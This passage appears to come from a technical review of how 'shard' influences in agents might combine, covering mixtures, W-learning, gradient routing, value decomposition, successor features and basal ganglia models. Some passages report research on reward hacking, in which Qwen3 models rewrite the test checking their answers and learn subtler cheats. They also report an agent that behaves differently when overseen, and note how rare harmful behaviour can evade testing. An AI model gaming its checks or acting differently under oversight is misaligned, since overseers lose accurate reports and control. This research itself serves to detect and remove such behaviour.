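The choice in the evening example could come up on two nights. If the person draws one shard for both nights and chooses dinner on the first, they are following the friendship shard with probability 0.70 / 0.71 = 0.986, so the probability of dinner on the second night is 0.69. If they redraw each night, it stays at 0.355. Strictly, an agent that draws once doesn't have a policy π(a|s), because its next action depends on its earlier ones even when s is the same. It has one only if s includes which shard is currently in control.

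The timing of the draw also changes how a rare, dangerous shard would show up. Suppose a shard has a weight of 0.01 and takes a harmful action with probability 0.9 whenever it is drawn, while the other shards never take that action. Over 100 steps, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.9 whether the draw happens at every step or once per episode. With a fresh draw at each step, about 60% of episodes contain at least one harmful action. With one draw per episode, only 1% do, but about 90% of the actions in those episodes are harmful. A tester who ran twenty episodes would almost certainly see harmful actions if the draw happened at each step, but would probably see none if it happened once per episode.

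### Winner-take-all rules

A mixture leaves no randomness about which component is in control if, at each step, one weight is 1 and the others are 0. It still needs a rule for choosing that component. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) compared several such rules on a simulated house robot that vacuums dirt, puts out fires, follows strangers, keeps out of the family's way and returns to a plug to recharge. Separate modules each learned values Q_i(s,a) from their own small reward. Each module then proposed the action a_i with the highest value, and the robot carried out one of the proposals.

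The obvious rule is to obey the module with the highest value. Humphrys's alternative, W-learning, obeys the module that would lose most by being ignored. Whenever another module wins, each loser adjusts a weight W_i(s) toward

Q_i(s,a_i) − (r_i + γ max_b Q_i(s′,b))

The first term is the return module i predicted for the action it proposed. The bracket is its estimate of the return after the winner's action, which is its reward r_i plus the highest return it predicts from the new state s′. The winner's weight stays fixed. Its own action was taken, so its loss is zero, and updating its weight toward zero would immediately put another module back in the lead.

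Humphrys illustrates the difference between the highest-value rule and W-learning with two modules and two actions. The first module values the actions at 1.1 and 1, and the second values them at 0 and 0.9. The highest-value rule picks the first action, whose values sum to 1.1. W-learning picks the second action, whose values sum to 1.9. It does so because the second module would lose 0.9 if the first action were taken, while the first module loses only 0.1 when the second action is taken.

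The table gives the robot's score in points per 100 steps.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One network learning all the goals | 6.285 |
| Hand-written strict order of priorities | 8.612 |
| W-learning, weights based on each module's own senses | 13.446 |
| Separate modules with a learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, weights based on the full situation | 14.871 |
| Highest value wins | 15.313 |
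| W-learning computed on the spot from shared actions | 18.212 |

The last method needs no stored weights. It starts from a random leader and lets any module that would lose more than the current leader replace it, until no module can. This took 2.3 rounds on average. The comparison is not quite even, because a genetic algorithm tuned the sizes of the modules' rewards for the four rules without a learned switch. The robot's world also explains why plain W-learning did poorly against the highest-value rule. Humphrys points out that most goals there amount to moving in some direction, so when one module values two actions about equally, the other modules usually do too, and cases like the two-action example rarely arise.

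None of these rules can choose a compromise that no module proposes. Suppose the friendship shard values dinner, desk and coffee at 10, 0 and 8, and the work shard values them at 0, 10 and 8. Each shard would lose 10 if the other decided, so W-learning picks dinner or the desk, with a total value of 10, while coffee would give 16. Humphrys recognised this and described a rule that picks the action with the highest sum of values, but didn't test it. He expected it to dither between goals and to favour safe options, since no single module could impose a risky action on the rest.

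### What the gate contributes

A mixture of simple shards can produce behaviour that none of them could produce alone. *Peirce in the Machine* (Rushing, 2025), a philosophy of science paper, attributes this to the gate. The paper compares mixtures whose weights depend on the input with Bayesian model averages, whose weights are the same for every input. For example, a fixed average of straight lines is always a straight line, but a gate that switches between lines depending on the input can follow a curve.

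Rushing measures this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of data points that a class of yes/no classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines in a plane. Suppose a mixture sends each input on the number line to exactly one of n experts, drawn from a class of dimension m that stays the same when shifted along the line. The mixture then has a dimension of at least n × m. A fixed-weight average of n such classifiers can sometimes have a dimension no higher than m. But the general upper bound for averages is also about n × m, up to logarithmic factors, so the theorem shows an advantage only in some cases.

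The experiments also support this. On noisy polynomial data, mixtures of two to four linear regressions matched or beat a Bayesian average of linear regressions on held-out error. As classification tasks grew more complex, the Bayesian averages fell to slightly better than chance. The mixtures continued to perform well, though the two-expert mixture got somewhat worse.

This supports gating shards by context but does not favour mixtures over the additive model. When one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the mixture and the product give the same policy, so Rushing's theorem applies equally to a gated product. Rushing also does not settle whether the extra capacity makes mixtures more likely to memorise their training data. Shards and a flexible gate fitted to an agent's behaviour could likewise memorise the observed behaviour.

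### Networks with separate experts

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Turner and colleagues (2024) built an agent with two learned influences and a gate between them. Gradient routing changes only the learning step. Ordinary training uses each example to adjust every parameter, but gradient routing multiplies the adjustments by masks so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network.

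The agent moves on a grid of 5 by 5 squares, two of which, Diamond and Ghost, end the episode. The designers want it to go to Diamond, but they can tell which square it reached only if that square is under oversight. The agent observes which squares are under oversight. Its network has a Diamond expert, a Ghost expert and a gate Γ(s) between 0 and 1. Reaching either square earns a reward of 1. After an episode that ends on an overseen square, the update changes only the matching expert and pushes the gate toward that expert. After any other episode, the update changes the whole network. To steer the trained agent, the designers set the gate to 1 everywhere, which switches the Ghost expert off.

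Cloud and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, but it isn't a mixture in the sense above. The gate averages the experts' internal outputs, and a linear layer then turns the average into logits:

z(s,a) = Γ(s) · z_Diamond(s,a) + (1 − Γ(s)) · z_Ghost(s,a)

This averages logits, so it is a logarithmic pool. It matches a mixture only when the gate is 0 or 1. Training pushes the gate toward those values, and the designers set it to one of them for steering.

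The steered agent did reasonably well with 1% oversight. With 5%, it matched the other methods at six times as much oversight at the end of training. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for Ghost whenever the designers could see it, learned to avoid Ghost under oversight and to go to a nearby Ghost otherwise. At 10% oversight, an idealised comparison agent with true labels for a random sample of episodes needed three to four times as many training steps as gradient routing to reach the same performance, but its final return was about 0.2 higher.

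That gap arises because the steered agent, which almost never heads for Ghost, still walks into Ghost when Ghost lies on the shortest path to Diamond. Switching off a shard that seeks something doesn't create a shard that avoids it. A separate shard with a strong preference against Ghost could have vetoed the move under a product rule.

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing and the gate separately. With routing but a gate fixed at 0.5, the experts specialised early in training but on average lost that specialisation later. With a gate but no routing, they did not specialise reliably, so reinforcement and a gate weren't enough to reliably produce two distinct influences in this small network.

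Experts in larger networks sometimes specialise without such labels. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) studied robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements, with a router that selects among experts. The experts performed distinct skills and reused them across tasks. In one failed task, the robot cycled through the same two skills more than five times, moving to a cup, trying to grasp it and letting go. This pattern alone can't show that the experts differ, because a router that always sends the same kind of moment to the same expert would produce it even with interchangeable experts. The study therefore also tested choosing experts by hand, which joined skills together better than the learned router did. The learned router had failed to combine skills in new ways, so the limitation was in the gate.

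*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to the original gradient routing work. To prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend, Ward, Hu and colleagues added two sets of neurons, called adapters, to every layer of a language model. A monitor flags some of the hacks, and the flagged examples update only the "forget" adapter, while all other examples update both. Both adapters are active throughout this training, without a gate, so their influences act together inside the network. The developers delete the forget adapter at the end.

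Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in an arithmetic game where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. The monitor recognised only the crudest rewrite. Penalising flagged answers taught the model a subtler cheat, which it used about 26% of the time. With routing, the model used the crude cheat on up to 38% of attempts during training, but it almost never cheated after the deletion, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. With the same two adapters but no routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

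In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks. When prompted to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for the untrained model and 80% for a model with the adapters but no routing. Without that prompt, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, and each method had only one training run.

Deleting an influence that has always acted alongside another can also damage what remains. To prepare the "retain" adapter to work alone, Ward and colleagues trained it by itself on some of the data. Without this step, performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of six small test environments and below the untrained model's in another. Useful skills can also end up in the "forget" adapter and be lost when it is deleted. Having one shard act at a time avoids the first problem only in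 situations where the remaining shard has already had control. Cloud and colleagues warn that a module has had no training in situations another module used to handle, so there is no reason to expect it to act well when it takes them over.

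## Shards as value functions that are summed or compared

Value functions can explain why a shard that favours distant doughnuts gives a high score to the door that leads to them, which the additive model leaves unexplained. Suppose each shard i has its own reward r_i, such as 1 for eating a doughnut, and contributes a Q-function Q_i(s,a) for that reward alone. A door then scores well if going through it tends to lead to doughnuts, even when no doughnut is in sight.

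An agent can add the shards' values for each action, or compare whole policies by how well each would serve all the shards together. Dividing a sum of values by a temperature τ gives logits of the same form as the additive model's, with u_i = Q_i/τ, but each shard's values now depend on the agent's later actions, which the other shards also influence.

### Summing values under one policy

If the total reward is the sum of the shards' rewards, then for any policy π the total value is the sum of the shards' values:

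Q^π(s,a) = Σ_i Q_i^π(s,a)

This follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The identity requires every term on the right to be calculated for an agent that follows π.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent on this identity in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each subagent has its own reward function and learning process and reports a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They preferred this to having subagents recommend actions. Summing can select a compromise that no subagent would recommend, such as coffee in the earlier choice between dinner and the desk.

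The result depends on how the subagents learn. After the agent takes action a in situation s and arrives in s′, a subagent can move its estimate Q_i(s,a) toward either of two targets:

Sarsa: r_i + γ Q_i(s′,a′)

Q-learning: r_i + γ max_b Q_i(s′,b)

Here a′ is the action the whole agent takes next, while the maximum picks the action that would be best for subagent i alone. Russell and Zimdars showed that Sarsa leads to the best policy for the total reward and that separate Q-learning does not. According to *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they used a counterexample to show that Q-learning fails.

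Summing also requires the shards' rewards to be in comparable units. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which uses "soft" values that also reward randomness in the policy, notes that a low-priority subtask with large enough rewards can override a high-priority one. A shard that should always take precedence, such as one that opposes stepping off a cliff, therefore needs either a very large reward or a different combination rule.

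### The control assumption

Q-learning goes wrong here because each subagent's values describe a future in which that subagent controls every later action. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition* uses Russell and Zimdars's name for this mistake, the "illusion of control". The summed values then contain the left-hand side of the following inequality where the right-hand side belongs:

Σ_i max_b Q_i(s′,b) ≥ max_b Σ_i Q_i(s′,b)

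The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every subagent. When the subagents' best actions differ, the agent overestimates the value of the situation.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how summing the values of subagents, which it calls advisors, can leave an agent stuck. In its simplest example, the agent can stay put, collect a reward r₁ that counts only for advisor 1, or collect a reward r₂ that counts only for advisor 2. Collecting either reward ends the episode. Staying put is worth γr₁ to advisor 1 and γr₂ to advisor 2, because each advisor's values are calculated as if the agent will pursue that advisor's goal next, after a delay of one step. If both rewards equal 1 and γ = 0.9, staying put has a summed value of 1.8, while collecting either reward has a summed value of 1. The agent therefore stays put, and because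 the values are the same at every step, it never collects either reward.

Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Unlike the donkey, whose options are equally good, the agent strictly prefers to wait, so a random tie-break would not help. A softmax would eventually make the agent stop waiting, because every action keeps some probability, but at a temperature of 0.1 the agent in this example would wait about 1,500 steps on average.

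Attractors also arise when the agent has no action for standing still. Laroche and colleagues place it next to a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away, so that a step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two. Walking into the wall has a summed value of 3γ², and walking toward a fruit has γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall has the higher value for any γ between 0.5 and 1 (2.43 against 2.36 when γ = 0.9). Humphrys had expected that an agent that sums its modules' values would dither between goals. This example shows how that can happen even when each module's values are exactly right for the future it assumes, in which the agent goes straight to that module's fruit.

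Heavier discounting prevents attractors if every move is reversible, no reward is negative and the outcomes of actions are certain. In that case, γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1) is low enough, where |A| is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the bound is 1/3. Attractors are also impossible if no action is ever worse for any advisor than losing one turn. This holds in some scheduling problems, where work on one job only delays the others, but not in navigation, where walking toward one goal can take the agent further from another.

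The more direct fix is to change which future the values describe. Laroche and colleagues tested this on Pac-Boy, a game played in an 11-by-11 maze with two randomly moving ghosts. Each fruit earns 1 point, and touching a ghost loses 10. Each advisor was assigned one possible fruit location.

| Later actions that each advisor's values describe | γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best ones for that advisor | 0.9 | Goes to the centre and waits there until a ghost comes close |
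| The best ones for that advisor | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Random ones | 0.9 | Rarely collects every fruit |
| The ones the whole agent will take | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

Values based on random actions can't create attractors, but they make the agent too cautious. For example, it would avoid a bridge because moving at random on it could lead to a fall. The agent with γ = 0.4 played well but was short-sighted, and when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, it lost track of distant fruits. The agent whose advisors evaluated its actual policy did better even with noise that had 100 times the variance.

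Laroche and colleagues proved that this repair leads to the best overall policy if every advisor sees the full situation. An advisor that sees only its own fruit cannot predict where the others will steer the agent, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the agent still learned well in their tests. Making the values accurate therefore partly removes one advantage of separate value functions, that each can ignore most of the world.

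The same trade-off determines whether shards have independent effects. Suppose an agent can stay at home, worth 0, or step into a hallway that may contain juice, a friend or both, and it has time for only one of them. Each is worth 1 and arrives a step later, so with γ = 0.9 either alone gives the hallway a value of 0.9. If both are there and each shard's values are calculated as if the other goal were absent, the total is 1.8, and at a temperature of 1 the interaction contrast is zero. If the values reflect what the agent will do, the total is 0.9 and the contrast is 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9. Adding independent values therefore overestimates the return when goals conflict, while accurate values make the shards interact even though the agent only adds them. The two versions agree when the agent can reach both goals without losing value on either.

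Some evidence suggests that the inaccurate version better describes what networks learn. Laroche and colleagues trained a small network to predict values from 1,000 example situations on a 5-by-5 grid containing five fruits. Exact values of the best policy would have produced better play, but they were harder to learn than summed values with the control assumption. Learning each advisor's values separately and then adding them was faster still. A network with limited experience might therefore settle on independent shards, which are easier to learn but sometimes cause it to get stuck.

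### Successor features

An agent that sums shard values evaluates how well an action serves each shard separately. Alternatively, the agent can start with a set of complete policies and evaluate how well each would serve all the shards. To do this, it has to know, for example, how much juice it would pick up on the way to its friend.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, represent this information with successor features. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The vector φ records what happened at that step, for instance whether the agent reached cheese or a corner, and w says how much each of these counts. For any policy π,

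Q_w^π(s,a) = ψ^π(s,a) · w, where ψ^π(s,a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The successor features ψ^π are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. They satisfy the same kind of recursion as ordinary values, with features in place of rewards, so standard methods can learn them. They do not depend on the weights w, so when preferences change, the agent only has to multiply the successor features by the new weights. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal whose desire for water and food depends on how thirsty and hungry it is.

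*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the weighted sum with a commute. One route has a length of 4 and passes a café whose coffee rates 3 and whose food rates 5. With weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. When the agent is hungry and the weight for food is 1, the same route is worth 2.

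In shard terms, the weight on a feature can be the gate of the corresponding shard. The friendship shard would be a weight on time spent with friends, which rises when a friend is near. This separates an influence on what counts as good from a stored way of behaving, which the word "shard" tends to merge. The stored policies may be cached behaviours, but every active shard can evaluate each of them.

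### Generalized policy improvement

Successor features turn a set of policies into values, and generalized policy improvement turns those values into a decision. At each step, the agent:

1. reads the current weights w;
2. computes ψ^π_i(s,a) · w for every stored policy π_i and every action a;
3. gives each action the highest of its values across the policies;
4. takes the action with the highest result.

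The agent then repeats the procedure in the next situation, where a different stored policy may score highest. Barreto and colleagues' 2020 article shows how this can create a route the agent has never followed. The best commute for a certain set of weights goes to café A, then café B, then the office. The agent knows one route that goes directly to café A and then to the office, and another that goes through a park to café A and then to café B. It takes the first route to café A, evaluates its options again there and switches to the second.

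Barreto and colleagues proved that this procedure cannot do much worse than the best stored policy. Suppose that every estimated value is within ε of the true one. Then the resulting policy π satisfies, for every situation and action,

Q^π(s,a) ≥ max_i Q^π_i(s,a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

With exact values, ε is 0 and the new policy is at least as good as every stored one. Suppose the agent takes an action because following policy 1 afterwards would give a certain value. In the next situation it can continue with policy 1, so it switches to policy 2 only if that would give at least as much. The same holds at every later step, so the total never falls below the original value. This argument does not depend on how the agent obtains the policies and their values, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the theorem does not require successor features.

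The error term grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. If each estimate is off by at most 0.02, the guarantee falls by 0.4 when γ = 0.9 and by 4 when γ = 0.99.

A further theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for new weights w when it has stored the best policies for weights w₁, w₂ and so on:

loss ≤ [2/(1 − γ)] · (φ_max · min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε)

Here φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, and ‖w − w_j‖ is the distance between the new weights and the old. If two tasks' rewards differ by at most δ at every step, then any policy's value differs between them by at most δ/(1 − γ). The old task's best policy therefore loses at most twice that amount in the new task, because its own value may be lower there by up to δ/(1 − γ) and another policy's value may be higher by up to the same amount. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer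 in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, start their later analysis from this largest gap between reward functions. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and weights of (1, 1) in place of (1, 0.9), it allows a loss of 2 in a task where no policy could collect more than about 14.

### Cheese and a corner

Summing and comparing can lead to different choices. For example, a maze-running agent might have a cheese shard and a corner shard, both with a gate of 1, and two stored policies. Policy 1 heads for the cheese and policy 2 heads for the corner. The table gives the expected discounted totals of (cheese, corner) if the agent takes one of three actions and then follows one of the policies.

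| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.65, 0.3) |
| Policy 2 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.0, 1.0) | (0.3, 0.65) |
| Cheese under policy 1 plus corner under policy 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best total under a single policy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The third row sums the cheese shard's value and the corner shard's value, each under its own policy, and an agent that maximizes this sum takes action 3. But the sum of 1.3 for action 3 counts the cheese the agent would get by following policy 1 and the corner it would get by following policy 2, and it can't follow both. Taking action 3 and then following either policy yields only 0.95. Generalized policy improvement takes action 1 or action 2, with a guaranteed total of 1.0.

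Action 3 may still be the right choice, because a policy the agent has not stored might collect more of both after it than either stored policy does. If policies 1 and 2 are the best possible for their own goals, the true best total after action 3 lies between 0.95 and 1.3, and after action 1 or 2 it lies between 1.0 and 1.2. Summing uses the upper end of each range, and policy improvement uses the lower end. Which choice is better depends on whether the maze allows a good compromise, though only policy improvement comes with a guarantee.

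Changing the gates affects the two rules differently. If the corner gate falls to 0.5, both rules pick action 1. The summing agent picks action 3 whenever the corner gate is between about 0.78 and 1.29 times the cheese gate. The comparing agent never picks action 3, whatever the gates are, because one of the other actions always has a higher value under a single policy.

Opening the gates separately and then together can also distinguish the two rules. At a temperature of 0.1, the cheese shard alone lowers the log-odds of action 3 over action 1 by 3.5 under either rule, and the corner shard alone raises them by 4.5. Summing predicts that both shards together raise them by 1.0, so the interaction contrast, the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is zero. Policy improvement predicts a change of −0.5, because actions 3 and 1 then have values of 0.95 and 1.0, so the contrast is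 −1.5. For action 2 over action 1, the contrast is zero under both rules. An experimenter who offered only the cheese and the corner, without the compromise (action 3), would therefore not see the difference.

### What the comparison achieved in experiments

Barreto and colleagues (2016) tested the method on a simulated agent that moved through four rooms, picked up objects of three classes and headed for a goal. Every 20,000 steps a new task began with different rewards for the classes, for 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies by an earlier method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated two-joint robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions improved on all 12, including the 8 for which it had no policy of its own.

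The 2020 article includes a test that is closer to shards. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid of coffee and food items learned one policy that sought coffee and another that sought food. Given a positive weight on coffee and a negative weight on food, the agent immediately collected coffee while avoiding food, although it had never practised avoiding anything. The gradient-routing agent of Cloud and colleagues could not do this and still walked into Ghost. The coffee agent could because it had learned how much food each action would bring as a side effect, so the negative weight counted against actions that led to food.

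Ordinary Q-learning trained on this task eventually did better, because the comparing agent was limited to what it could assemble from its two policies. In the commute example, an agent that knew no route linking café A to café B would likewise never find one by comparing. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* applies the same model to human choices.

### Gates that change along the way

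The guarantee requires the weights to stay fixed for the whole future that the values describe. Shards' gates open and close as the situation changes, so this condition often fails.

Suppose four squares lie in a row: the corner, X, Y and the cheese. The agent has one policy that goes straight to the cheese and another that goes straight to the corner. The cheese gate is 1 in X and 0 elsewhere, and the corner gate is 1 in Y and 0 elsewhere. The agent therefore moves right from X toward the cheese and left from Y toward the corner. It alternates between X and Y forever and reaches neither goal, although either stored policy would have reached its goal within two steps. Each value estimate is correct for the weights in force at the time. The policy-improvement argument fails because the value that justified the step from X included cheese, which has zero weight in Y.

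If the gate is a function of the situation, treating g_i(s) · r_i(s,a) as an ordinary reward restores the guarantee, because both Q-decomposition and policy improvement apply to it. The stored values must then include the gates that the agent will have later. In the row of four squares, for example, the cheese is worth nothing to an agent in X, because the cheese's gate will have closed by the time the agent arrives. The agent also loses the convenience of successor features, since it must learn new values whenever the gates' response to situations changes.

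Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, built agents that anticipate such changes. The reward depends on a motivation vector μ, with one number for each need, such as thirst or hunger. For salt, μ might normally be −1, so that salty food is unpleasant, and rise to +1 after a diet without salt. The Q-function takes the current motivation as an input and counts later rewards at the motivation the agent will have then:

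Q(s,a,μ) = E[μ₀ · r₀ + γ μ₁ · r₁ + γ² μ₂ · r₂ + …]

Someone who shops while hungry and buys too much is acting on their current weights. An agent with this value function would account for being less hungry after dinner.

In Shuvaev and colleagues' main test, the agent moved between four rooms, each satisfying a different need. Every need grew by 1 per step up to a maximum of θ, and entering the matching room gave a reward equal to its current level and reset it to 0. An agent that stayed in one room would earn 1/2 per step on average, and one that went back and forth between two rooms would earn 1. If θ was high enough, touring all four rooms and spending three steps in each would earn 10/3. The 41 networks, trained with different values of θ, learned to go back and forth when θ was low and to tour when it was high. With the motivation input switched off, only one of 41 networks learned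 the tour, although it was the best strategy in about three quarters of the cases.

A similar network had to find the shortest route through three of ten cities, with a motivation of 1 for each unvisited target. It succeeded in 82% of 50 tests. The group also recorded 149 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia, in three mice that were expecting either water or an air puff. Both the mice and a trained network had one population of cells that responded to positive rewards and another that responded to negative ones. This division between good and bad outcomes does not show that separate needs have separate value functions.

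These networks are a weaker model of shards than they appear, because a single network takes all the needs as input and computes one value, so its response to thirst can depend in any way on hunger. They show that an agent can plan for changes in its own motivation, but not that it does so by combining separate parts.

Another solution is to hold the weights fixed for a while. *The Option Keyboard* (2021) does this with options, which are behaviours that run over several steps until a stopping condition is met. Each basic skill is a key with its own artificial reward, and a combination of weights on those rewards is a chord. The agent evaluates its stored skills under the chord and acts by policy improvement until the option ends. The method combines skills through their rewards to preserve the intentions behind them, and the paper tests it on a resource-management problem and a simulated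 four-legged robot. In shard terms, something chooses a set of gates and keeps to it. The agent would stop going back and forth between X and Y if it kept its first choice for two steps.

The original keyboard used hand-picked keys. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces them with skills that the agent discovers itself. The agent learns which situations tend to follow which, extracts independent directions from these predictions, and turns each direction into a skill. The keyboard then combines these skills.

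### Where the separate rewards come from

The value-based models need a reward or feature for each shard, which the designers usually supply. Laroche and colleagues divided the game Pac-Boy into subtasks by fruit. They also describe the hybrid reward architecture of van Seijen and colleagues (2017), which divided Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest Atari games for learning agents, into hundreds of subtasks and learned their values in parallel. It beat the game, although its values were calculated as if later actions would be random and did not guarantee good play.

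Value functions divide more naturally in agents with several bodily needs, because each need can have its own. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes the general problem as satisfying conflicting demands with a single body. Homeostatic models reward an agent for keeping its internal state near a set level. *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compared an agent with one learner per need to an agent with a single learner for all needs. The modular agent explored more without any added incentive, adapted better when the environment changed and coped better as the number of needs grew. This is the best argument that separate value functions might be worth having, though the researchers built the separation into the agent.

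The 2016 experiments of Barreto and colleagues are a partial exception. In some runs the agent learned its own features from the first 20 tasks. It then reached good performance faster than the agent given exact features, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave it more to learn from. Shards are supposed to be inactive most of the time, so if that explanation is right, their sparseness may make learning harder.

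Work on language models has also begun to split rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) object that the usual methods reduce a long attempt at a task to one number before updating the model. They divide the reward among a fixed list of subtasks, compare each attempt with others in its group on each subtask, and assign the credit to the steps of the attempt where that subtask mattered to the outcome. In ScienceWorld, a text-based environment of science tasks, each training step took 10.9% less time than with a single number. The model still has one policy and no separate value functions for the subtasks, so the division affects what training reinforces but does not specify how influences combine when the model acts.

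## Shards as competing channels in models of the basal ganglia

In every model so far, the agent always acts, because a policy or a comparison of values always yields an action. Models of the basal ganglia assume instead that the brain does nothing by default. In vertebrates, this group of deep brain nuclei constantly inhibits the regions that drive movement, and the animal acts when that inhibition lifts from one region. The models describe how possible actions that need the same muscles compete, when one wins, and what suppresses the rest.

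A reader of Pope and Turner's original essay noticed that action selection in the basal ganglia resembles shards bidding, and quoted a popular account of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, makes decisions. Each small region of its pallium, the forerunner of the cerebral cortex, specialises in one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator. The region sends the basal ganglia a bid whose strength depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state, and the region with the strongest bid controls the muscles. The reader thought that Pope and Turner might have independently rederived an existing theory from neuroscience, and hoped that someone would work out the mathematics of shards. Much of the mathematics for competing bids already existed. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998), in *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, used the word "bids" for the signals that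 different brain systems send to the basal ganglia.

### The selection problem

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, describe the selection problem as a conflict between systems that all need something they can't share, such as the animal's muscles. Their example is an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can do only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, a single number for how urgent it is. Feeding's salience depends on external cues, such as visible food, and internal ones, such as low energy reserves. Even a weak sign of a predator should give escape a high enough salience to interrupt a meal.

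A good selector also needs properties that the saliences alone don't provide. A system with a slight lead should win quickly and outright, and the losers should not distort the winner's movements. The animal should not dither between eating and drinking as hunger and thirst alternately take a slight lead. Redgrave and colleagues suggest positive feedback that raises the salience of whichever behaviour is in control.

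Redgrave and colleagues argue for a central selector because it needs fewer connections. If each of n systems inhibits every other, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections, but if each only sends a signal to a central switch and receives one back, it needs 2n. Three systems need six connections either way, but a hundred need 9,900 with mutual inhibition and 200 with a central switch. Redgrave and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia are this switch, although they expect that the brain also makes many selections elsewhere without a central switch.

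The switch works by disinhibition. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly, which inhibits their targets in the thalamus and brainstem. Humphries and Gurney, in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, put the rate at about 60 spikes per second in primates. Cells in the striatum, the main input nucleus, can silence part of the output and so release one target. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers used a drug to silence the output cells in rats. The rats could not resist turning toward and biting anything that touched their whiskers, and they did not get used to repeated touches. Their head and mouth movements remained well coordinated, which suggests that the basal ganglia control whether such a movement happens and other circuits control how it is carried out. The experiment supports the idea that the basal ganglia hold movements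 back, but it doesn't show how they compare competing requests for movement.

### Selection and control pathways

Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (2001), in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia. I*, proposed a circuit that compares competing actions by their salience. Each action has a channel, a group of neurons in every nucleus, and channel i receives the salience s_i of its action. In the selection pathway, striatal cells with D1 dopamine receptors inhibit only their own channel in the output nuclei, while the subthalamic nucleus excites all the output channels. A channel's output falls when the inhibition it receives outweighs the shared excitation. The control pathway consists of striatal cells with D2 dopamine receptors and the external globus pallidus, which limits the activity of the subthalamic nucleus.

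Without the strengths of the individual connections, the circuit is:

D1_i = f[(1 + λ) s_i]

D2_i = f[(1 − λ) s_i]

STN_i = f[s_i − GPe_i]

GPe_i = f[Σ_j STN_j − D2_i]

OUT_i = f[Σ_j STN_j − D1_i − GPe_i]

STN and GPe are the subthalamic nucleus and the external globus pallidus, and λ is the background level of dopamine. The function f is zero up to a threshold, which can differ between nuclei, and then rises linearly to a maximum of 1. The output nuclei have a threshold low enough that they fire even without input.

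A simplified version shows why the model needs the control pathway. This version omits the D2 cells and the link from the pallidum to the output, and the pallidum inhibits every subthalamic channel by the subthalamic total T. With n active channels, T = Σ_j (s_j − T) = Σ_j s_j − nT, so T = Σ_j s_j / (n + 1). The output of channel i is 0.3 + 4T − 3s_i, limited to the range 0 to 1. The resting output is therefore 0.3, and the weights 4 and 3 are only illustrative.

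| Active saliences | Output of channel 1 | Output of channel 2 | Output of channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0 | 0.27 | – |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 |

The strongest channel has an output of 0 in each row, so its action goes ahead. When channel 3 becomes active, it raises the shared excitation, which blocks channel 1, while its own stronger inhibition releases its action. If the pallidum stops inhibiting the subthalamic nucleus, T becomes the sum of the saliences. Channel 1 then has an output of 0.9 when it is alone, and every output reaches the ceiling of 1 as soon as a second channel is active. The feedback prevents this because, for n equal saliences s, it limits T to ns/(n + 1), which is less than s. Humphries and Gurney call this property capacity scaling.

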